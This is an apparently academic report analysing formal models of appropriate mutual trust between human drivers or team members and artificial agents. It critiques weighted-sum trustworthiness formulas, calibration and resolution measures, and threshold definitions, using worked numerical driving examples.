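Expression 6 combines the three qualities into one estimate of trustworthiness:

B_a(TW_h(a, τ, ε)) = W · [B_a(Ab_h(τ, ε)), B_a(Ben_h(a, τ, ε)), B_a(I_h(a, τ, ε))]

Ab, Ben and I stand for ability, benevolence and integrity, τ is the task as before, and ε (epsilon) is the environment. W is a list of weights, one for each quality. The agent multiplies each belief by its weight and adds the results. The term for ability has no a because skill does not depend on who the trustor is. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the sum is 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.27 = 0.79.

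Centeio Jorge later made the weights depend explicitly on the task and the environment. Ability might count most for lifting a heavy rock, and integrity for a morally sensitive decision. But any weighted sum has the basic weakness that a high score on one quality makes up for a low score on another.

Someone who can barely drive but is devoted to the agent and entirely honest could score 0.1 for ability and 1 each for benevolence and integrity. With equal weights, her trustworthiness is 2.1 / 3, or 0.7. An agent that lets anyone with a score above 0.6 drive would therefore let her drive.

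A designer might respond by giving ability a weight of 0.8 and the other two qualities 0.1 each. Her score drops to 0.28, but a skilled driver with no benevolence or integrity now scores 0.8. No choice of weights works if each quality is indispensable. Someone who completely lacks one quality and has the others in full scores 1 minus the weight of the missing one. To keep that score below 0.6, each weight would have to be more than 0.4, but then the three weights would add up to more than 1.2 instead of 1.

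Errors about individual qualities can also cancel out in the sum. Suppose the agent rates a driver's ability, benevolence and integrity at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, while the true values are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. With equal weights, both totals are 0.7, so the agent's trust looks appropriate. But because it overestimates her ability, it may leave her to handle a skid she can't control, and because it underestimates her benevolence, it may override her when an explanation would have been enough. An evaluator should therefore compare the qualities one by one before looking at the total.

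One alternative is to multiply competence by willingness. A driver with competence 0.1 and willingness 1 then scores 0.1, and a driver with zero in either quality scores zero. Multiplying suits tasks that fail when either quality is missing. It also resembles the logic of Herzig and colleagues, which requires a belief in both ability and intention.

Multiplying competence by willingness does not solve the second problem, since 0.9 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.9 are both 0.45. It also assumes that the two are independent. Suppose a driver could carry out 80 of the agent's next 100 instructions and would be willing to carry out 80. Multiplying gives a prediction of 64. If she is willing exactly when she is able, because she knows her limits, she will carry out all 80. If she is reluctant only about instructions she could have carried out, she will carry out 60. An agent with enough data should estimate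 how often she is willing when she is able, and multiply her competence by that rate.

In their 2024 chapter, Centeio Jorge and colleagues keep the weighted sum. They acknowledge that more complex structures may be appropriate but do not say which ones.

### Fitting the list to the task

The same chapter argues against using one model of trustworthiness for every situation. Centeio Jorge and colleagues built a taxonomy of sixteen features, nine of the task and seven of the team, starting from one that Parashar and colleagues had made for human-robot teams. The idea is to describe the situation by these features first, then choose the krypta that matter in it and the manifesta that reveal them.

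Criticality is the risk involved in doing the task or failing at it, on a scale from low to severe. A rescuer choosing whom to help first may need integrity or great ability, whereas a low-risk step on an assembly line may require less of both. Time is how urgent the task is. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suspect that it affects the decision to rely on a teammate more than the assessment of that teammate. In an emergency, we may let a teammate carry a victim even if we would not trust that teammate to do it when we had time to do it ourselves.

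A team's lifespan affects how much its members can learn about one another. People who work together for months can form detailed beliefs about each other's benevolence and integrity. Members of a temporary team may have to rely on swift trust, which they form immediately from surface impressions, information from elsewhere and a general propensity to trust, and adjust later. Hierarchy may also matter. People might expect more integrity from a coordinator than from a teammate who carries out instructions, and a nurse's trust in a surgical machine may depend on how much the surgeon trusts it.

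These features can conflict. Centeio Jorge and colleagues say that a rescue may require integrity because it can involve moral decisions. They also say that rescuers who have just met will probably not have time to form beliefs about each other's integrity, and that perhaps integrity is not important in such a short-lived team. But how much integrity a task requires does not depend on how much the trustor can find out. A rescuer who has to choose between two victims needs integrity even if he met his teammates ten minutes ago. Swift trust is a way of forming beliefs under time pressure, and it does not make the qualities that teammates had no time to assess irrelevant.

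An evaluator should first choose the krypta (the internal qualities that make a teammate trustworthy) based on what the task requires, and only then ask which of them the trustor can observe. If a quality matters but the trustor can't observe it, the evaluator should record it as unknown, because giving it a weight of zero would imply that it doesn't matter.

The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as a method of choosing qualities. In the fog, the lane instruction is critical and urgent, which suggests considering the driver's skill and her readiness to obey. She may also have driven the car for years, which would allow the agent to model her benevolence and integrity in detail. The taxonomy has no rule for deciding whether to use only the first two qualities or all four, or for turning any feature into a weight.

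### From benevolence and integrity to willingness

Centeio Jorge eventually preferred the shorter list for artificial trust in humans. Her 2026 dissertation keeps the weighted sum of ability, benevolence and integrity as an illustration but drops the 2021 formulas for benevolence and integrity. Its later chapters describe human trustworthiness as competence and willingness for a specific task. She made this change after a user study in which people's choices seemed to depend more on the costs and benefits of each task than on their relationship with their artificial teammates. She had also found it hard to translate abstract psychological qualities into behaviour that an agent can observe.

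In their 2022 model, Centeio Jorge and colleagues had already added perceived cost and perceived benefit to Mayer's list of ability, benevolence and integrity. They linked ability to competence, and benevolence and integrity to willingness. People tend to choose the easier of two tasks that offer the same reward, but which task is easier varies from person to person. Someone with a photographic memory, for instance, may easily collect a product that another person would have to search for.

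Suppose the agent in the car recommends a detour that adds 20 minutes to avoid an icy bridge. The driver is skilled and honest and wishes the agent well, so she scores highly on all three of Mayer's qualities. But she is late for work, so she takes the bridge. An agent that directly estimated her willingness to take the detour could have predicted this, because willingness can include preferences that benevolence and integrity leave out.

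Competence and willingness are also easier to use when a team divides up its work. The Coactive Design method of Johnson and colleagues includes a table for comparing what the humans and machines in a team can do. Centeio Jorge added willingness and external factors to the table, so designers can see when the most capable teammate would rather not do a task.

A drawback of the shorter list is that it leaves out how the trustee does the task. A driver may be able and willing to reach the hospital in ten minutes, but do it by running every red light. The agent and the driver share the goal of respecting society's ethical norms, so the agent should not consider her trustworthy for the trip. The evaluator can either add integrity back to the list for tasks like this or write the standard into the task, as in "reach the hospital without breaking the law". The second option keeps the list short,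 but it works only for standards that someone thought of in advance.

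## The conditions for appropriate mutual trust

After choosing the qualities on which trustworthiness depends, an evaluator next states what must be true of the driver and the agent at the same time. In 2021, Centeio Jorge and colleagues stated these conditions in three short expressions, which mix a definition of appropriate mutual trust with other things that may help a team achieve it.

### Several claims in one chain

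With a for the agent and h for the human, the expressions are:

(3) T(a, h) ≡ B_a(TW_h(a)) ≡ TW_h(a)

(4) T(h, a) ≡ B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))) ≡ B_h(TW_a(h)) ≡ TW_a(h)

(5) B_a(TW_a(h)) ≡ TW_a(h)

The sign ≡ usually means that two things are equivalent. The first ≡ in expression 3 fits this reading, since the agent's trust in the driver is by definition its belief about her trustworthiness. The second links a belief, which may be false, to a fact, so reading it as equivalence would mean that an agent could never misjudge a driver.

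Expression 4 also includes a second-order belief, which is a belief about someone else's belief. B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))) is the agent's belief about the driver's belief in its trustworthiness, or its estimate of how much she trusts it. The chain therefore combines a definition of the driver's trust with the claims that the agent has estimated her trust correctly and that her trust matches the agent's trustworthiness.

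Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose the agent's trustworthiness is 0.6. If the driver trusts it at 0.9 and the agent estimates her trust at 0.9, the estimate is correct but she overtrusts the agent by 0.3. If she trusts it at 0.6 and the agent estimates her trust at 0.9, her trust is appropriate but expression 4 is false. In the second case, an evaluator who used the whole expression to test the driver's trust would attribute the agent's error to her.

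The links are easy to confuse. In their discussion, Centeio Jorge and colleagues write that the agent's belief in the human's trustworthiness should correspond to the facts, but they give the formula B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))) ≡ B_h(TW_a(h)), which means that the agent is right about how much the human trusts it. The formula that fits their sentence is B_a(TW_h(a)) ≡ TW_h(a), the second half of expression 3.

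The group's 2024 chapter repeats the chains, adding the task and team configuration. In her 2026 dissertation, Centeio Jorge separates the definitions from the claims, using = for the first and ≈ ("approximately equals") for the second. Without the task and the environment, her version is:

T(a, h) = B_a(TW_h(a)) and B_a(TW_h(a)) ≈ TW_h(a)

T(h, a) = B_h(TW_a(h)) and B_h(TW_a(h)) ≈ TW_a(h)

She states the requirement about the agent's second-order belief separately. The new sign also shows that errors can add up along a chain. If the agent's estimate of the driver's trust is within 0.1 of her actual trust, and her trust is within 0.1 of the agent's trustworthiness, the agent's estimate can differ from its trustworthiness by up to 0.2. How close two values must be to count as a match is a separate decision.

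### Two conditions and four aids

By the definition of appropriate mutual trust that Centeio Jorge and colleagues give, only two things have to be right. Four others can help:

| What has to be right | In symbols | Part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's trust in the driver | B_a(TW_h(a)) ≈ TW_h(a) | Yes |
| The driver's trust in the agent | B_h(TW_a(h)) ≈ TW_a(h) | Yes |
| The agent's belief about the driver's trust in it | B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))) ≈ B_h(TW_a(h)) | No |
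| The agent's belief about its own trustworthiness | B_a(TW_a(h)) ≈ TW_a(h) | No |
| The driver's belief about the agent's trust in her | B_h(B_a(TW_h(a))) ≈ B_a(TW_h(a)) | No |
| The driver's belief about her own trustworthiness | B_h(TW_h(a)) ≈ TW_h(a) | No |

The 2021 expressions cover the first four rows. Centeio Jorge and colleagues mention the human's belief about the agent's trust but do not formalise it, because designers can directly manipulate only the agent's beliefs. The last row is the human counterpart of expression 5.

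They describe the missing condition as the human believing that the agent trusts the human appropriately, and they explain why. A driver could meet that condition by wrongly believing that the agent judged her fairly when it had underrated her. The condition in the fifth row instead requires her to be right about how much the agent trusts her. To tell whether its judgement is fair, she must also judge herself accurately, since a driver who overrates her own skill will think an accurate agent unfair.

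The four aids do not guarantee appropriate trust. A driver may trust an agent at 0.9 when its trustworthiness is 0.6. She still overtrusts it even if the agent knows both numbers, but knowing them lets the agent notice the problem and act on it.

The aids are also not always necessary. Centeio Jorge and colleagues say that to trust the human appropriately, the agent must also accurately estimate the human's trust in it. They ask whether an agent can trust someone to follow an instruction if that person does not trust the agent. They also regard a trustee's trust in the trustor as a sign of benevolence, which makes the trustee more trustworthy. These are good reasons for the agent to consider the driver's trust, but they don't show that it has to. An agent with a record of 500 instructions could predict quite well how often the driver will obey without knowing why she does. Elsewhere in the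 same passage, Centeio Jorge and colleagues say only that the agent "may" need this second-order belief about the human's trust.

The agent's belief about the driver's trust becomes more useful when that trust changes suddenly. Suppose she has obeyed 95 per cent of instructions, but this morning a false alarm made her brake hard for nothing. An agent that relied only on her record would still expect her to obey the next instruction, whereas one that tracked her trust could expect her to hesitate. The belief's usefulness also depends on the task. Her trust in the agent affects whether she follows its instructions, but probably has little effect on how well she steers when the display is blank.

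The driver's belief about the agent's trust can matter too. Centeio Jorge suggests that people who believe a robot does not trust them will probably cooperate less with it and so become less trustworthy. Suppose the agent correctly rates the driver's trustworthiness for following instructions at 0.9, but takes the wheel for a routine sensor test without explaining why. She concludes that it thinks she is incompetent and starts ignoring its instructions. Her trustworthiness drops to 0.4, so the agent now overtrusts her by 0.5 even though its belief hasn't changed, and none of the 2021 expressions would reveal the cause.

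Telling the driver what the agent thinks of her would correct her belief in this case. But if the agent really did rate her poorly, the news might make her less cooperative. Centeio Jorge says researchers still need to study how people react to such news.

### Comparing the right two things

Centeio Jorge and colleagues also tried in 2021 to say when trust becomes overtrust, marked with an up arrow, or undertrust, marked with a down arrow:

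(7) B_a(TW_a(h)) > B_a(TW_h(a)) → T(a, h) ↑

(8) B_a(TW_a(h)) < B_a(TW_h(a)) → T(a, h) ↓

As printed, these expressions compare the agent's estimate of its own trustworthiness with its estimate of the driver's. The two need not be equal. Suppose the agent's trustworthiness is 0.9 and a learner driver's is 0.5, and the agent estimates both correctly. According to expression 7, the agent overtrusts her, although its trust matches her trustworthiness. If the agent rates both itself and the learner at 0.7 when her trustworthiness is 0.3, neither expression applies, although the agent overtrusts her by 0.4. Taken literally, the expressions would allow appropriate trust only between teammates the agent considers equally trustworthy.

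The expressions were probably meant to compare B_a(TW_a(h)) with B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))), which concerns the human's trust in the agent, T(h, a). The text immediately after them states that the agent's belief in its own trustworthiness should match its belief about the human's belief. Replacing the terms would not be enough to fix the expressions, because the arrows would then point the wrong way. If the agent rates its own trustworthiness higher than it thinks the driver does, then as far as it can tell, she undertrusts it.

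In their 2024 chapter, Centeio Jorge and colleagues changed the comparison. Without the task and team configuration, their new version of expression 7 is:

B_h(TW_a(h)) > B_a(TW_a(h)) → T(a, h) ↑

Both sides now concern the agent's trustworthiness, and the arrow points the right way. However, the label is still T(a, h), which is the agent's trust in the human. It should be T(h, a).

The new comparison also mixes a definition of overtrust with a test for it. The left side is the driver's actual trust, which the agent can only estimate, and the right side is the agent's belief about its own trustworthiness, which may be false. A definition has to compare the driver's trust with the agent's actual trustworthiness, B_h(TW_a(h)) > TW_a(h). To test for overtrust, the agent has to use its own beliefs about both, B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))) > B_a(TW_a(h)).

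Centeio Jorge's dissertation replaces both expressions with a goal for the agent. It should act so as to minimise

|B_a(B_h(TW_a(h))) − B_a(TW_a(h))|

This is the absolute difference between the agent's estimate of how much the driver trusts it and its estimate of its own trustworthiness. The agent has both estimates, so it can calculate the difference. It would also need to track which estimate is larger, because the absolute difference alone doesn't distinguish overtrust from undertrust.

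### Why the agent's own check can mislead

The agent can reduce this difference to zero while the driver's trust is still wrong. Suppose the agent's trustworthiness is 0.6, but the agent estimates it at 0.8. If the driver's trust is also 0.8 and the agent knows this, it calculates a difference of zero, even though she overtrusts it by 0.2.

One can see what the check leaves out by splitting the real mismatch into three parts:

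real overtrust = overtrust the agent sees + how far it underestimates the driver's trust + how far it overestimates itself

In the example, this is 0.2 = 0 + 0 + 0.2. The check captures only the first term. It is reliable when the other two are zero or cancel out, and the agent can't confirm this just by comparing its own beliefs again.

Acting on the check can also do harm. Centeio Jorge and colleagues imagine an agent that realises the driver doesn't think it is intelligent and starts to justify its instructions, possibly leading her to trust it more. This helps if the agent is more trustworthy than she thinks. But suppose its actual trustworthiness is 0.6, the agent estimates it at 0.8, and she trusts it at 0.6. Her trust is correct, but the agent concludes that she undertrusts it by 0.2. If it persuades her to trust it at 0.8, the difference it is trying to minimise falls to zero, but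 she now overtrusts it.

A match between the driver's trust and the agent's self-estimate may not be independent evidence that her trust is appropriate. The car might show her the agent's own confidence of 0.8, and she might believe it because she has no other information. Because she copied the self-estimate, her trust would then match it whatever the agent's real trustworthiness was.

Expression 5 is meant to rule out such errors by requiring the agent to be right about itself. But whether it holds depends on how the agent actually performs, so someone has to compare the agent's self-estimate with outside evidence. The agent's trust in the driver has to be checked in the same way.

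### When trust changes trustworthiness

So far, this report has mostly treated trustworthiness as fixed. But if the driver's trust in the agent makes her more trustworthy, and the agent's trust in her makes it more trustworthy, the right level of trust for each depends on the right level for the other. Centeio Jorge and colleagues recognise that the human's and the agent's beliefs depend on one another, and suggest that the agent's trust in the human may rise when the human's trust in the agent does. They do not work out the consequences of this mutual dependence. The derivation that follows is not theirs, and its numbers are invented.

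Let t_a be the agent's trust in the driver and t_h the driver's trust in the agent. Suppose that

driver's trustworthiness = 0.5 + 0.4 t_h

agent's trustworthiness = 0.6 + 0.3 t_a

A driver with no trust in the agent still follows half of its instructions, because she would have done those things anyway. With complete trust, she follows nine out of ten. An agent that trusts her warns her early and lets her act, whereas one that doesn't is a worse partner because it keeps taking the wheel.

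For trust to be appropriate in both directions, t_a must equal the driver's trustworthiness and t_h must equal the agent's:

t_a = 0.5 + 0.4 t_h

t_h = 0.6 + 0.3 t_a

Substituting the second equation into the first gives t_a = 0.74 + 0.12 t_a. The only solution is t_a = 0.74 / 0.88, or about 0.84, which makes t_h about 0.85.

The team doesn't reach these values in one step. If both start with trust of 0.5, the driver's trustworthiness is 0.70 and the agent's is 0.75. If each then corrects its trust to match the other's trustworthiness exactly, their higher trust raises the driver's trustworthiness to 0.80 and the agent's to 0.81, so both undertrust each other again. After another perfect correction, their trustworthiness is about 0.82 and 0.84. The gaps keep shrinking because each side's trustworthiness changes by less than half as much as its trust.

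An error in one side's trust can also change how much trust is appropriate from the other. Say a friend has told the driver that such cars are dangerous, and her trust stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does. The agent should then trust her at 0.70 rather than 0.84. That level of trust is appropriate, but she would be more trustworthy if she were not mistaken about the car.

#### Two matches instead of one

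Cooperation may depend on a threshold. Suppose the driver's trustworthiness is 0.9 if she trusts the agent above 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise. The agent's is 0.8 if it trusts her above 0.5, and 0.3 otherwise. There are now two ways for both to be right:

- The agent trusts the driver at 0.9 and she trusts it at 0.8. Both trust enough to cooperate, so both deserve this trust.
- The agent trusts the driver at 0.2 and she trusts it at 0.3. Neither trusts enough to cooperate, so both deserve this distrust.

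Mutual trust is not appropriate when one party's trust is high and the other's is low. For example, if the agent trusts the driver at 0.9 but she trusts it at only 0.3, she doesn't cooperate, so her trustworthiness is 0.2 and the agent overtrusts her by 0.7.

The trusting team and the distrustful team both meet the definition of appropriate mutual trust, so we can't use appropriateness to judge which is better, although almost anyone would rather be in the first car. One of the propositions accompanying Centeio Jorge's dissertation is that high mutual trust contributes to a team's effectiveness only when it is appropriate. The example suggests that appropriate mutual trust may, in turn, contribute very little when it is low. An evaluator should therefore report how high trust and trustworthiness are, as well as whether they match.

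A single mistake can move a team from the good match to the bad one. Suppose the agent's camera mistakes the driver's sunglasses for closed eyes. The agent's trust in her falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so it undertrusts her by 0.5. Because it no longer trusts her enough to cooperate, its own trustworthiness drops to 0.3. She notices and lowers her trust to match. She then stops cooperating too, and her trustworthiness drops to 0.2. The agent now overtrusts her by 0.2, so it lowers its trust again. Both levels of trust are then correct, and an evaluator who arrives at this point will find nothing wrong unless they ask how the team got there.

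Centeio Jorge similarly warns that if a machine repeatedly rates people as untrustworthy and withholds tasks or information from them, those who think the rating is wrong may start to distrust the machine in return. They may even bypass or sabotage it, and by then the rating may have become accurate.

#### Trusting and feeling trusted

In the threshold example, each side's trustworthiness depends on how much it trusts the other, a mechanism Centeio Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2021. The dissertation adds that people may become less trustworthy when they believe the agent does not trust them. This second mechanism gives different results.

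Suppose the driver's trustworthiness is 0.9 if the agent trusts her above 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise, while the agent's is 0.8 if she trusts it above 0.5 and 0.3 otherwise. Suppose also that each knows how much the other trusts them. The agent's trust in the driver then matches her trustworthiness at either 0.9 or 0.2, however much she trusts the agent. Her trust in the agent matches its trustworthiness at either 0.8 or 0.3. Mutual trust is therefore appropriate in four combinations, and in two of them one party has high trust in the other while the other has low trust in return. For example, the agent can appropriately trust the driver at 0.9 while she appropriately trusts it at only 0.3.

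An evaluator should look for different things depending on why the driver cooperates. If she cooperates because she trusts the agent, evidence that it works well should make her more likely to cooperate. If she cooperates because she feels trusted, the agent may work perfectly and still lose her cooperation because of how it appears to judge her. Both mechanisms could operate at once.

### From pairs to teams

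In a team of n members, each can trust the n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) directed trust relations. A pair has two and a team of ten has ninety. Appropriate mutual trust requires trust to match trustworthiness in all of these relations.

Averaging trust errors across a team can hide a serious error in one relation. In a team of four, trust might match trustworthiness perfectly in eleven of the twelve relations while one member overtrusts another by 0.84, which gives an average error of only 0.07. If that relation is between a nurse and the system that recommends a patient's medication, accurate trust in the other eleven doesn't protect the patient. An evaluator should look first at the relations in which one member relies on another for something important.

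The number of second-order beliefs grows even faster with team size. Each member can have a belief about how much each other member trusts each of that member's teammates, which makes n(n − 1)² beliefs for a team of n. A pair has two, a team of four has 36, and a team of ten has 810. No one is likely to keep track of 810 beliefs, so a designer has to decide which ones could change what the team does.

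Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024), three of whom co-wrote the 2021 paper, argue in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* that counting relations between individuals is not enough. They searched psychology and computer science databases for studies of mutual or team trust in human-AI teams and found 186 articles, of which only four met their criteria. Two of the four were experiments, and both measured trust from the point of view of a single human member. The four articles date from 2018 to 2020, but the imbalance seems to have lasted. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, still find that studies with both humans and artificial agents typically cover only the human's trust.

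Ulfert and colleagues propose a framework with three kinds of trustee: an individual, a dyad (a pair of members) and the whole team. Their example team of two humans and two artificial agents has six dyads and twelve directed relations between individuals, eight of which are between a human and an agent. Centeio Jorge adds that people can trust a dyad they do not belong to. If each of the four members has a view of all six dyads and of the team, that adds 24 beliefs about the trustworthiness of dyads and 4 about the team to the 12 about individuals, for a total of 40.

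These extra beliefs are necessary because one often can't work out a dyad's trustworthiness from that of its members. Suppose a driver and an agent each brake in time in 90 per cent of emergencies, and their failures are independent. If either can stop the car alone, the pair succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If both must act, the figure is 81 per cent. If each waits for the other to act, it may be close to zero. A passenger could therefore judge both the driver and the agent correctly and still badly overtrust the pair.

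Appropriate trust is harder to define for a whole team. Ulfert and colleagues describe a team's trustworthiness as its overall level of ability, benevolence and integrity, and team trust as its members' shared perception of the team as a whole. They acknowledge that there is no clear definition of how best to estimate team trust. For a specific task, an evaluator could compare each member's expectation of the team's success with how often the team succeeds. This would cover the team's performance but not whether the team treats its members well.

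Ulfert and colleagues also define trust differently. In their framework, trust in an individual, a dyad or a team includes a belief about its trustworthiness and a belief about the trust relationship, such as "I trust the human team member". This makes the definition circular, because the belief that one trusts someone already relies on the concept of trust. Including the second belief also makes errors harder to locate. A nurse may be right that the medication system is reliable but wrong that the doctor trusts it. Under the 2021 account, her trust in the system is appropriate, and her mistake is a false second-order belief. An evaluator would do better to keep these two beliefs separate.

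Some of the beliefs may be missing, which Tielman and colleagues, like Herzig, distinguish from distrust. A nurse who joined the team this morning may have no opinion of the medication system, and an evaluator who enters that as a trust value of zero would wrongly conclude that she undertrusts it. A missing belief is hard to overlook in a pair, but in a team of ten where people come and go, many of the ninety relations may be blank at any given time.

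Team members may not form their beliefs about a teammate's trustworthiness independently. Ulfert and colleagues suggest that a nurse's distrust of an artificial teammate may affect how much a doctor trusts it. If five people distrust a medication system because they all heard the same report of a failure, their agreement is no better evidence against the system than the report itself. If the report was false, that one error has made all five people's trust in the system inappropriate. In 2021, Centeio Jorge and colleagues left this kind of influence to future research. Centeio Jorge's dissertation still concentrates on pairs because she thinks researchers need to understand those first.

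## Deciding what counts as a match

Each condition for appropriate mutual trust compares a belief with a fact, so an evaluator needs a rule for when the two are close enough. Centeio Jorge and colleagues concede that they do not have one. In different parts of their 2021 paper, they say trust should be "similar", "correspond" or be "equivalent" to trustworthiness. A driver whose trust differs from the car's trustworthiness by 0.1 might pass if similarity is enough, but would fail if equivalence is required.

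### Equality within a tolerance

The strictest rule is that trust must exactly equal trustworthiness. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, takes this ideal from Muir and describes calibrated trust as trust that "corresponds exactly" with a system's capabilities and performance. Mehrotra and colleagues also require the two to be equal.

Hardly anyone would pass this test. If the agent's trustworthiness is 0.9 and the driver puts it at 0.89, her trust counts as inappropriate, although few of her decisions could depend on a difference of 0.01. An evaluator also couldn't confirm exact equality, because they can only estimate trustworthiness from a run of cases. If an agent drives 90 out of 100 stretches of road safely, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its trustworthiness runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, so the evaluator can't conclude from this record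 that a driver who trusts it at 0.87 trusts it too little.

The obvious remedy is a tolerance, δ (delta). Trust is then appropriate if

|B_x(TW_y(x)) − TW_y(x)| ≤ δ

The evaluator should choose the tolerance δ before seeing any results, since a wide enough tolerance makes any level of trust appropriate. The tolerance can also differ for undertrust and overtrust. A hospital might accept nurses undertrusting a medication system by 0.2 but overtrusting it by no more than 0.05. The rule assumes that trust and trustworthiness are on the same scale, which is a problem for measurement.

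A tolerance still leaves two things open: how large δ should be, and whether trust has to match in every condition or only overall.

### A driver who is right on average

In this invented example, Ruth's car has an agent that can drive for her. Half the stretches of road she travels are clear and half are foggy. The agent drives safely with a probability of 0.9 on a clear stretch and 0.5 on a foggy one. Ruth drives safely with a probability of 0.75 on either, and she knows this. She trusts the agent at 0.7 in all conditions and hands over the wheel only when she expects the agent to drive more safely than she would.

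The agent's average trustworthiness is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7, which is how much Ruth trusts it. Because 0.7 is less than her own 0.75, she never hands over, and she completes 75 per cent of her stretches safely. If she let the agent drive on clear roads and drove in the fog herself, the proportion completed safely would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.825. Although her estimate of the agent's average is accurate, relying on it means she completes 15 fewer stretches safely out of 200.

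Ruth undertrusts the agent by 0.2 on clear roads and overtrusts it by 0.2 in fog, so her errors cancel out if the evaluator averages them. The evaluator should therefore compare trust with trustworthiness in each condition separately. The result also depends on the tolerance δ. Ruth's trust counts as a match in both conditions if δ is 0.2, but in neither if δ is 0.1.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

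Lee and See have separate terms for the ways trust can fail to match trustworthiness. Calibration is how closely a person's trust corresponds to what the automation can do. On a graph of trust against capability, well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and undertrust (which they call distrust) below. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust. Ruth's trust has no resolution because she trusts the agent equally at its best and its worst.

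One simple way to put a number on resolution is to divide the change in trust by the change in trustworthiness. For Ruth this is 0 / 0.4, or 0, and for someone whose trust matches in both conditions it is 1. Suppose two other drivers, Omar and Jan, own the same car and drive as well as Ruth does:

| Driver | Trust on clear roads | Trust in fog | Error in average trust | Change in trust / change in trustworthiness | Stretches completed safely |
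|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Omar | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1 | 82.5% |
| Jan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 | 62.5% |

Omar's average trust is the least accurate, but he gets the best result. He undertrusts the agent slightly everywhere, but he trusts it more than himself on clear roads and less than himself in fog, which is all he needs to decide who should drive. Jan's trust varies as widely as the agent's trustworthiness but in the opposite direction, perhaps because he mistakes the agent's hesitant driving in fog for caution. Lee and See describe resolution in terms of ranges, so an evaluator who uses their definition should also check that trust rises when capability does.

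Good resolution isn't enough either. A driver who trusted the agent at 0.5 on clear roads and 0.1 in fog would have the same ratio as Omar, but she would never hand over control and would do no better than Ruth.

Lee and See's third term, specificity, is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of the automation. A driver's trust has high functional specificity if she judges the agent's lane-keeping separately from its reading of road signs. Her trust has high temporal specificity if it follows moment-to-moment changes in the agent's capability instead of only long-term ones.

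Omar may know that the agent is worse in fog and still be slow to notice when fog arrives. Suppose the weather changes every four stretches and he always reacts one stretch late. In every eight stretches, he then drives one clear stretch that he should have left to the agent and lets the agent drive one foggy stretch that he should have driven himself. The share of safe stretches drops from 82.5 to 77.5 per cent. An evaluator who asked him at home how far he trusts the agent in each kind of weather would not detect the problem.

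Greater specificity isn't always useful. If the agent's trustworthiness is 0.9 in sunshine and 0.87 in drizzle, these drivers should hand over in both conditions, so they lose nothing by treating the two alike.

People seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See mention studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while others' changed relatively little. A strong general tendency to trust automation doesn't necessarily lower a person's resolution. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as an explanation worth investigating, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. An evaluator can't safely use someone's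 general trust in automation to predict how well that person's trust will follow its performance.

### The right side of a threshold

Ruth's decision depends on whether the agent drives better than she does, so her threshold for handing over is 0.75. One could call her trust appropriate when it falls on the same side of that threshold as the agent's trustworthiness. On clear roads, her trust of 0.7 is below the threshold and the agent's trustworthiness of 0.9 is above it, so her trust is inappropriate, and she keeps driving when the agent would drive better. In fog, both are below the threshold, so her trust counts as appropriate. It is 0.2 too high, but she still makes the right decision to drive herself.

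Mehrotra and colleagues list a similar definition from research on human-robot teams. Under this definition, people maintain appropriate trust when they use the robot for tasks it does better or more safely and do the tasks it does poorly themselves. Okamura and Yamada likewise define overtrust by comparing what the agent can do with what the human could do alone.

The threshold has to be the trustor's real alternative, not her belief about it. If Ruth wrongly thought she drove safely only 60 per cent of the time, she would hand over everywhere and complete 70 per cent of her stretches safely. Her trust in the agent would still be 0.7, and her new mistake would be about her own driving.

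This kind of match can also disappear without any change in the trust or the agent. If Omar takes a driving course and then drives safely 85 per cent of the time, his trust of 0.8 on clear roads is no longer enough for him to hand over, although the agent is still better there. He completes 85 per cent of his stretches safely instead of the 87.5 per cent he could have.

If trust differs at all from trustworthiness, any decision whose threshold lies between the two will go wrong. Trust that exactly equals trustworthiness avoids this error at every threshold. This is the best argument for the stricter rule, because an evaluator rarely knows every decision that someone will base on their trust.

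An evaluator can choose the tolerance δ by deciding how large a loss is acceptable. Ruth chooses wrongly only when her threshold lies between her trust and the agent's trustworthiness. She then loses the distance from the threshold to the agent's trustworthiness, which can't be greater than her trust error. On clear roads, for example, her error is 0.2 and she loses 0.15. With a tolerance of 0.1, acting on her trust reduces her chance of a safe stretch by at most 0.1, as long as she judges her own driving correctly.

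Another definition that Mehrotra and colleagues list does without levels of trust. It counts the share of tasks in which people use a model's prediction when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. In the study it comes from, this share was effectively the accuracy of people's final decisions. It works less well for driving, because Ruth can reject the agent's help and then make a mistake of her own:

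| Who drives | Agent used when it would succeed or rejected when it would fail | Stretches completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on clear roads, Ruth in fog | 70% | 82.5% |
| Agent everywhere | 70% | 70% |
| Ruth everywhere | 30% | 75% |

By this measure, letting the agent drive everywhere is as good as the best policy and far better than what Ruth does now, although it is the least safe of the three. The measure leaves out how well the person does without the agent, so it suits only tasks where rejecting bad advice is enough to get the right answer.

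The threshold rule also applies to the agent's trust in Ruth. Suppose the agent decides who drives, knows its own trustworthiness and trusts her at 0.6. It undertrusts her by 0.15, but this error would not affect who drives. The agent would still correctly drive on clear roads, where its own trustworthiness is 0.9, and let her drive in fog, where its own is 0.5. The error could still do harm if the car displayed the rating and Ruth took offence, so an evaluator who uses a threshold should say which decision it is for.

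### Enough trust for the mission

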